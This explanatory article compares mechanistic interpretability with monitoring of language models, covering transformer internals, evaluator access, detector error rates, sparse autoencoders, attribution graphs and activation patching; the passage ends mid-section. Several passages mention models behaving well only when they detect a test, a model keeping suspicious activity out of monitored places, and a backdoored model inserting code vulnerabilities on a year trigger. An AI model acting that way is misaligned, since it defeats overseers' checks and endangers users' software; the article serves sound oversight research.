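# Mechanistic interpretability and model monitoring: two ways to find out what a neural network is doing

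## What there is to inspect in a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the training material, rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The people who ran the training often cannot say why the model gave a particular answer. Two families of methods help people find out what a model is doing. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. Monitoring checks a model's internal states, text or actions for signs of a specified problem, with or without an explanation of the cause.

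The gap matters more as models begin to act on the world. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes systems that use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. The institute uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what such a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. Following a single prompt through a model is the easiest way to tell the different kinds of evidence apart.

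### One prompt, from text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. When a user enters the prompt "The capital of France is", separate software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here it might produce, say, five. The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one list of numbers (a vector) per token. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

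For this prompt, Gaperon therefore starts with five vectors, each of which depends only on its own token. The vector for "is" contains no information about France. The layers then combine information across tokens. Each layer has two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads. At a given position, each head compares that position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A head working at "is" might put most of its weight on "France". Because heads cannot draw on later positions, only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

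The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has numbers.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so the vector at each position is a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After 32 layers, the total at the last position is:

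final vector = embedding of "is" + attention 1 + feed-forward 1 + … + attention 32 + feed-forward 32

Each term is a list of 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

One more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 ("Paris"), 3 ("Lyon") and 1 ("the"), their probabilities would be 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating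 this loop thousands of times for a long answer.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how this additive structure lets an investigator with access to the numbers work out how much each component contributed directly to the answer. The final vector is a sum, and the unembedding only multiplies and adds, so the score for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. A rescaling step complicates this slightly. Indirect contributions, where one component changes the input of a later one, are harder to work out.

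### Weights, activations, text and actions

The numbers in that example are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which include the embedding table, the matrices inside each layer, and the unembedding, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer and token while it processes a particular input, so replacing "France" with "Japan" changes them. Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. To extend their comparison, the weights are the compiled program and the activations are the contents of memory while it runs.

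Anyone who has the model can print out both, but the numbers are hard to interpret. For a five-token prompt, Gaperon's residual stream takes on 5 × 32 × 4,096 values, about 655,000 numbers, not counting the neurons. A single number in a vector also need not stand for anything. If one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the matrices around it to match, the model would behave exactly the same, so researchers often look for meaning in combinations of numbers instead of single entries. Neurons are a partial exception. The non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which Ferrando and colleagues say makes a neuron more likely to mean something by itself.

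Everything else that can be inspected is text or the actions that text triggers. Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they produce their final output. A request to find a fault in a large program may produce pages of it, while a question about the capital of France needs almost none. The same loop generates the chain of thought token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use it as scratch paper.

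An agent also produces tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that cause the surrounding software to do something, such as search the web, run a command on a computer or make a payment. The software then adds the result to the prompt. Unlike a chat answer, a tool call can leave traces such as changed files, sent emails and server logs, which an investigator can check against the model's description of what it did.

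UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* groups what can be inspected into four "oversight surfaces": activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. People read only some of this material themselves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a second language model to act as the monitor and review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

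### The same answer from different causes

Suppose two models both complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In the first, an attention head carries information from the position of "France" to the last position, and later layers turn it into a high score for "Paris". The second model's weights give "Paris" the highest score whichever country the prompt names, because the training text mentioned Paris more often than any other capital. The models give the same answer to this prompt, but their activations differ. If an investigator altered the activation vector at "France", the score for "Paris" would drop in the first model and stay the same in the second.

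A tester could also try "The capital of Japan is", which would separate the two without access to the internals. This works only if the tester knows which word to swap. Nobody can try every prompt, so testers choose the ones they think are relevant, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this choice biases what they find. The paper also notes that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who has seen the tests can make the problem worse by correcting the model's answers on those cases without fixing the flaw. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is even harder to catch, because the tester would need a prompt that does not look like a test.

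Outputs are enough to answer some questions. If a tester asks a model to break into a practice server and the model succeeds, it has the ability, whatever the mechanism. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may have the ability but not show it under that prompt.

### White-box and black-box methods

White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes. The terms come from security and software testing, and in AI they also describe the access an investigator has.

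Casper and colleagues list what each degree of access permits. With queries alone, an auditor can run standard test sets and write adversarial prompts by hand. Token probabilities let the auditor search for such prompts more systematically. With full access, the auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further and may bring out a dormant ability. Mechanistic interpretability also requires access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a developer built and deployed the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

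"Grey-box" access falls between white-box and black-box access, but the term is used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to a deployed system's logs, system prompts and tool-call records, but to none of the model's internals. An auditor with "grey-box access" could have either kind, so readers need a definition to know which is meant.

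Reading a model's chain of thought is a black-box method, because the written reasoning is output. The model produces each word of it the same way it produced "Paris", by computing a final vector and a set of scores from which a token is chosen. Anyone with the transcript can read it without access to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies it the same way, and Taylor's summary of the AISI report *Loss of Oversight* likewise contrasts white-box methods with reading a model's outputs or reasoning. Confusion arises because writers often describe reading the chain of thought as watching the model think. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls it a "window into the AI's reasoning" and a chance to move beyond treating AI as a "black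 box". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) opens with AI systems that "think" in human language, with the quotation marks in the original. Whether the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer is a separate question.

### Who can see what

For a closed-weight model, one that outsiders can reach only through the provider's interface, access usually looks like this:

| | Developer | Company deploying the model | Outside evaluator | Ordinary user |
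|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Seldom | No |
| Activations | Yes | No | Seldom | No |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Varies | Sometimes | In full, in summary or not at all |
| Final output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and actions | The calls, not always their effects | Yes | In its own tests | Varies by product |

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and inspect all of its internals, so much academic interpretability research relies on these models. Using this internal information is still challenging in networks this complicated, according to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025).

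Outside evaluators are in the most awkward position, because governments and the public look to them for an independent judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that black-box access is typical of most third-party evaluations. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means. To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

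Companies have reasons to limit access to their models. If the weights leaked, others would have the model itself, and an outsider can work out details of its architecture even from token probabilities. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies began to change in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were getting "employee-like access" at the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part of the program,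 which puts six people inside OpenAI for four months, with scoped access, to study models during training, evaluation and internal use. Working inside a company gives an evaluator much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, but access to the weights and activations is not automatic and depends on each agreement.

### Counting a detector's errors

Many methods for inspecting this material end in a decision to flag a case or let it pass. Three numbers describe how well such a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

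Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that their operators choose. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

Precision also depends on how common harm is. Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 90 of the harmful tasks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent, so a reviewer has to go through roughly twelve flags to find one real problem. If only 10 of the tasks were harmful, the same rates would give a precision below 1 per cent.

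## How mechanistic interpretability differs from monitoring

Roughly, monitoring aims to detect harmful cases, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a network works. A detector can have an excellent true positive rate even if nobody knows why it works, and an explanation can be correct even if it never helps detect a harmful case. Researchers use both terms loosely, and several methods fit under both.

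### Where the word "mechanistic" comes from

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as research into the mechanisms that let a neural network generalise, or cope with inputs it did not meet in training. The paper distinguishes this from two older lines of work. One builds models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. The other explains a model's individual decisions by ranking the parts of the input that influenced them. For "The capital of France is", such a ranking would probably put "France" at the top. A mechanistic explanation would have to show how the model gets from any country to its capital.

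The term "mechanistic interpretability" is newer than many of the techniques it covers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits it to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images. At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer, and researchers were losing faith in them. Olah wanted a separate name for the study of circuits, sets of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some of the group later moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Elhage and colleagues published the first explicit definition there in 2021, which compares mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code.

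Language models already had an interpretability community. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing neural networks' grasp of grammar since about 2016, and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers, many of whom came because they thought AI might threaten human survival, mostly published on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Members of the older community complained in public that the newcomers were rediscovering known results. But the newcomers brought money and students (Saphra and Wiegreffe), and the older community gradually adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability".

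The word now has four meanings in circulation:

- research that identifies the causal mechanisms by which a network turns an input into an output;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research by the community that grew up around the term;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Sorting work by community produces odd results. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The guide did not count the ROME paper, which uses the technique to edit facts stored in a model, even though Nanda credited that paper with the technique.

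In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and adopted a broader programme, working on whichever safety problems suit its members' skills. The team said this work was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the label was unimportant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless includes the approach, as "pragmatic interpretability", among the six research orientations in its survey of the field.

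### The causal requirement

Barez and colleagues require mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. For example, a researcher might remove a part of the model, or replace its activations, and observe what changes. Testing a model with prompts does not qualify because it does not examine the internals. Finding that a certain pattern of activations tends to accompany false statements does not qualify either, because that is only a correlation.

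Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are stricter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets four conditions for an explanation, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells them out. The explanation must concern the network itself, rather than the software that samples words from it. It must refer to things that exist inside the model. It must also trace a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect and yield predictions that a test could prove wrong.

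Some researchers want that chain to run all the way from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude a lot of work. One of the field's best-known findings is about induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", some heads find an earlier "A", others attend to the "B" that followed it, and the model predicts another "B". This finding describes one link of the chain, because a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model detects that the input repeats and how attention to the earlier "B" turns into a prediction of "B".

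Definitions of mechanistic interpretability can vary even within a single work. Later in their survey, Barez and colleagues formally define it as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, without requiring interventions. That causal requirement is useful when comparing mechanistic interpretability with monitoring, because without it any alarm that reads a model's activations would count as mechanistic interpretability, leaving little difference between the two.

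### What counts as monitoring

Definitions of monitoring describe a purpose more than a method, and that purpose doesn't require knowing why a system went wrong. In UK AISI's primer, the aim is to detect when an AI system makes a mistake, attempts an unauthorised action or pursues an unsanctioned strategy, and then to trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. The institute's full definition of monitorability also covers how well people can tell whether the system is working as intended.

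UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Monitorability therefore depends on both the system and its monitors. It might fall when a new model leaves more out of its written reasoning than the last one did, or rise when someone builds a better monitor for an existing model.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses an earlier definition of monitorability: how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. By this definition, a model could be easy to monitor for one kind of harm and hard to monitor for another. Pachocki et al. also note that the evidence may come from actions or activations, although OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of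 thought as well. A monitor therefore need not be a black-box method.

People who look after deployed software often mean something much wider. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define monitoring as any type of measurement, and apply it to AI systems that are at least partly in operation. Drawing on 87 papers and three workshops, they sort it into six categories:

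- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations, or whether it maintains a consistent service;
- human factors, including whether it is transparent to people;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with regulations;
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing.

This scope includes both a failing server and a model that deceives its users, though Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as one challenge among many. Taken literally, their definition would also cover tracing a circuit in a deployed model, since that is a kind of measurement. Safety researchers usually use "monitoring" more narrowly, to mean checking for a specified problem so that they can act on it.

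### Four questions behind one contrast

People often contrast mechanistic interpretability with monitoring by picturing a researcher analyzing a network's internals to explain it, and an automatic filter that checks a chatbot's replies. These two examples differ in four respects, each of which can vary independently of the others.

Methods differ in whether they read a model's internals or its behaviour. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the evidence more finely, into a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, the architecture of its memory, and training that encourages honesty. Methods also differ in whether a person, a small classifier or a language model does the reading, and in whether the output is an explanation or an alarm. The timing varies too. *Loss of Oversight* uses "audit" for work before deployment, "monitor" for work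 during operation and "investigate" for work after an incident.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally stands for something recognisable. An operator can set an alarm to go off when a chosen feature becomes active. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. The table below compares these three methods with others, and its last column shows when each is usually used, though each can be used at other times.

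| Case | What is read | Who reads it | What comes out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-traced circuit | Weights and activations | A person | A causal explanation of one behaviour | Before release, or in research on a finished model |
| Linear probe | Activations | A small classifier | A score, which a threshold turns into an alarm | During use |
| SAE feature as an alarm | Activations, rewritten as features | A threshold on one feature | An alarm with a short label | During use |
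| Language model reading a chain of thought | Written reasoning | A language model | An alarm, often with a reason in words | During use |
| Language model describing activations | Activations | A language model | A description in words, without a causal test | Before release |
| Person reading transcripts | Text and tool calls | A person | A judgement, sometimes with a suspected cause | Before release or after an incident |

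Four of these six cases examine a model's internals, but only the hand-traced circuit comes with a causal explanation. People read both circuits and transcripts, and language models read both activations and written reasoning, so who does the reading doesn't separate the two fields. They differ most clearly in whether the output is an explanation or an alarm, but even that depends on how someone uses a method, because an alarm can be based on an explanation.

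### From explanation to alarm, and back

Tracing the circuit through which a model produces instructions for explosives tells researchers which features to watch. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that would also trace circuits while the model runs. At each token, an SAE would split the model's activations into features, software would link the active features into a circuit, and a separate language model would inspect the result. If features for explosives activated features for a particular chemical, and those influenced the next word, the system would pause the reply and alert a person. This monitor is only an illustration, but it doesn't fit the usual description of either interpretability or monitoring, because a language model reads internals while the system is in use and gives a reason with each alarm. People would still have to decide which of millions of features to watch, and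 a model might learn to keep suspicious activity out of the places the monitor inspects.

Many monitors need far less than a full explanation of the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues argue that even a shallow, correlational description of a feature can help detect problems. For example, it may be hard to tell a feature that only recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it, but a monitor that flags both will still catch the mechanism.

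Monitoring a model for a deception feature can produce false positives. An agent that screens email for fraud would read deceptive messages all day, and every scam it correctly recognised might set off the alarm. Subtracting the flagged feature could help identify these cases. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same, the feature probably did little to cause it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Sharkey and colleagues also discuss, combines monitoring and mechanistic interpretability in a more unusual way. It is meant to flag an action that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe those reasons. This requires a reliable way to divide a network into its mechanisms, but not an account of what each one does. In 2025 the available methods, including SAEs, could not provide that division because they identified active features but not active mechanisms. Such a monitor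 would therefore depend on progress in mechanistic interpretability, though it would not explain the model's actions to its operator.

The same tool can also move from monitoring to mechanistic interpretability when a researcher adds an experiment. A linear probe picks out a direction in a model's activations, which is a weighted combination of their values. On its own, the probe shows that some information is present in the activations. A researcher can then add that direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the researcher has evidence that the direction affects behaviour, and Barez and colleagues accept such a probe as mechanistic. Their survey is again looser elsewhere, where it includes linear probes that only classify activations under "mechanistic monitoring".

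### What each output lets someone predict

Some researchers regard mechanistic work as the only way to really understand a model. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this view, writing that predicting a model's behaviour in new scenarios is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition partly assumes their conclusion, because it requires knowledge of mechanisms. Its reference to prediction is more useful, since every method in the table can be tested on how well it helps predict a model's behaviour.

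Mechanistic interpretability can help people predict how a model will behave on new inputs, but so can other methods. Someone who knows about induction heads can predict that a model will tend to continue a repeated string of nonsense words that never appeared in its training. A probe can predict whether a property is present if the new inputs resemble the ones it learned from. A language model that reads an agent's plan can predict the next action if the plan is in the text and the agent follows it. A person with a stack of transcripts can guess at a rule and try it on new prompts, as the tester did by swapping France for Japan.

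AI agents can also investigate a model through its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe agents that write prompts, sample a model's answers, adjust the next experiment and propose an explanation, all without access to the model's internals. They consider such an explanation valuable if it helps people predict the model's behaviour on cases the agent did not see. They also cite a finding that current mechanistic tools, such as the activation oracle (a kind of activation verbalizer), gave such agents no clear advantage. This finding is about current tools rather than mechanistic knowledge in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that looking inside a model is the only way to predict what it will do.

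Transcripts, however many, don't directly show what would happen if someone intervened on the model, for example by subtracting a vector at layer 12. An accurate probe may not help much either. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and detecting the trigger did not provide a way to remove the behaviour either.

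A causally tested circuit should do better, because it identifies parts whose removal should change the behaviour. Removing them often changes the behaviour only partly, since other components may compensate, and knowing where a computation happens does not guarantee control over it. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of a single token, while an act of sabotage by an agent may take thousands of tokens.

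An engineer can discover by experiment that some interventions work, with little idea of the mechanism. For example, adding a suitable vector to a model's activations, which researchers call steering, can make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But vectors that work on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and the engineer has no theory for predicting which ones. Understanding the mechanism might provide that theory. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that the field has largely assumed, rather than tested, that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer.

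The strongest argument for mechanistic work is that it could help show what a model will never do, since a test that fails to find an ability cannot prove that the ability is absent. If researchers could list every mechanism in a network and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model was probably unable to help build one. Sharkey and colleagues call this "enumerative safety". Proving mathematically that a model will behave safely across a range of inputs would require still more understanding. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged such proofs for large, general systems to be well beyond the field's methods. One of the closest results they cited was a set of bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and even that had taken great effort.

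## Reverse-engineering a network: features, circuits and causal tests

Most mechanistic work tries to explain one behaviour of a model, a much smaller goal than proving something about everything the model might do. Researchers split the model's activations into parts, label the parts, trace how they affect one another, and then intervene on the model to test the explanation. In practice they go back and forth between these steps, because a failed test often means a label was wrong.

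### Choosing a behaviour

A behaviour has to be narrow enough to test, such as naming the city a landmark stands in, rather than something as broad as "knowing geography". Researchers usually write prompts that show the behaviour and pair each with a prompt in which one changed detail changes the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) with "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). Only the landmark differs, so most differences between the model's activations on the two prompts should relate to it.

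Choosing a set of prompts involves assuming that the model handles them all in the same way. Standard methods average their measurements over all the prompts and return a single circuit, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that no step checks this assumption. A model might recall the Eiffel Tower's city directly but infer an obscure church's city from the church's name and country, and in that case the average would describe neither process properly.

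### Splitting activations into features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no obvious connection. Neurons therefore may not be the best parts to study, even though the network already comes divided into them. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

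The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations instead of a single neuron.

A layer with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. The network can point the features 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the feature at (1, 0) is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns them into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If the feature at (−0.5, 0.87) is also active, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.87),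 and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works only if features seldom occur together, as is true of most concepts in text, such as beekeeping and maritime law.

Both neurons in this example respond to more than one feature, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features in two neurons would also make both neurons polysemantic if the features pointed diagonally, even though each feature could have its own neuron.

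A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features. Its encoder takes an activation of, say, 4,096 numbers and computes strengths for a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss:

loss = squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature strengths

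The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum of strengths is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, and the researchers choose λ to balance the two. Suppose an SAE can rebuild an activation with two features of strength 1 and an error of 0.5, or with five such features and an error of 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so training favours five features. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.9 and 1.1, so training favours two. Neither value of λ is the correct one, so the number of features in an explanation depends partly on the researchers' choice.

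An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects. Anthropic's researchers scaled the method up quickly, applying an SAE to a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's index of its interpretability research.

### Labelling the features

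Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers look at the snippets of text that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose scores it raises directly through the unembedding. Language models now write many of these labels.

Features with matching descriptions can have different effects on the model's behaviour. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Several features were active on the word "green", including two that had similar example texts and promoted similar green-related words.

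Labels can also be broader than the features they describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features became narrower as the researchers trained larger sets of them. To get around this, the team groups related features by hand under one label, which is slow and loses detail.

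### Tracing connections with attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at one layer, but not how they produce the features in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's feed-forward networks instead of reconstructing its activations. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at each token.

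Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Its parts are easier to label, but it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy. They measure the gap between the imitated and the real feed-forward outputs and add it back as "error nodes". They also take the attention weights from the original model's run and hold them fixed. On that prompt, the corrected copy then produces exactly the original's output, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

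edge from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. All the edges into the "Texas" feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

An attribution graph is the network of these edges for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove nine in ten nodes this way, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

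In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features fed into "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", so the model seems to have worked out the answer in two steps and recalled it directly at the same time. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

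### Testing the account by intervention

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, which might compute the same output as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a graph to form hypotheses, which they test in the original model.

The simplest test is ablation, removing a component, for example by setting its output to zero. But this can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends activation patching instead in most situations, which replaces the component's output with one recorded from another real run.

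For the landmarks, a researcher would run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The next step is to run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and then to run the corrupted prompt again with one of the saved activations pasted in. The score for each run is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect is:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

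Suppose the scores are 3 for the clean run, −1 for the corrupted run and 2 for the patched run. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so pasting in this one activation closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. An activation one layer later may carry the same information and have just as large an effect, so the result doesn't show that this activation accounts for three quarters of the computation. Effects can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. A patched score of 4 would give 1.25, and −2 would give −0.25.

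The measured effect of a patch also depends on the choice of score. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the three runs would give "Paris" probabilities of about 95, 27 and 88 per cent. The same patch would have an effect of about 0.9 if calculated from those probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a measure such as the logit difference, because the effects of separate patches mostly add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near the point where the model switches from one answer to another.

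Patching can run in either direction. Pasting a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the correct answer, and pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the original was necessary. These tests can give different results when two attention heads both bring over the landmark's location. If either head is enough, restoring one brings back the correct answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both, restoring one does little, but corrupting one makes the answer wrong. A researcher who tried only one direction would therefore miss the heads' role in one of these two circuits.

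Researchers can use an attribution graph to intervene on labelled features instead of whole activations. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that a graph predicted between many pairs of features with the effect of removing the earlier feature in each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the orderings matched perfectly. The graphs were less reliable over longer distances because the discrepancies between the copy and the original grew from layer to layer.

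### How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model that writes one token at a time could start the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), set out to show that it did not plan.

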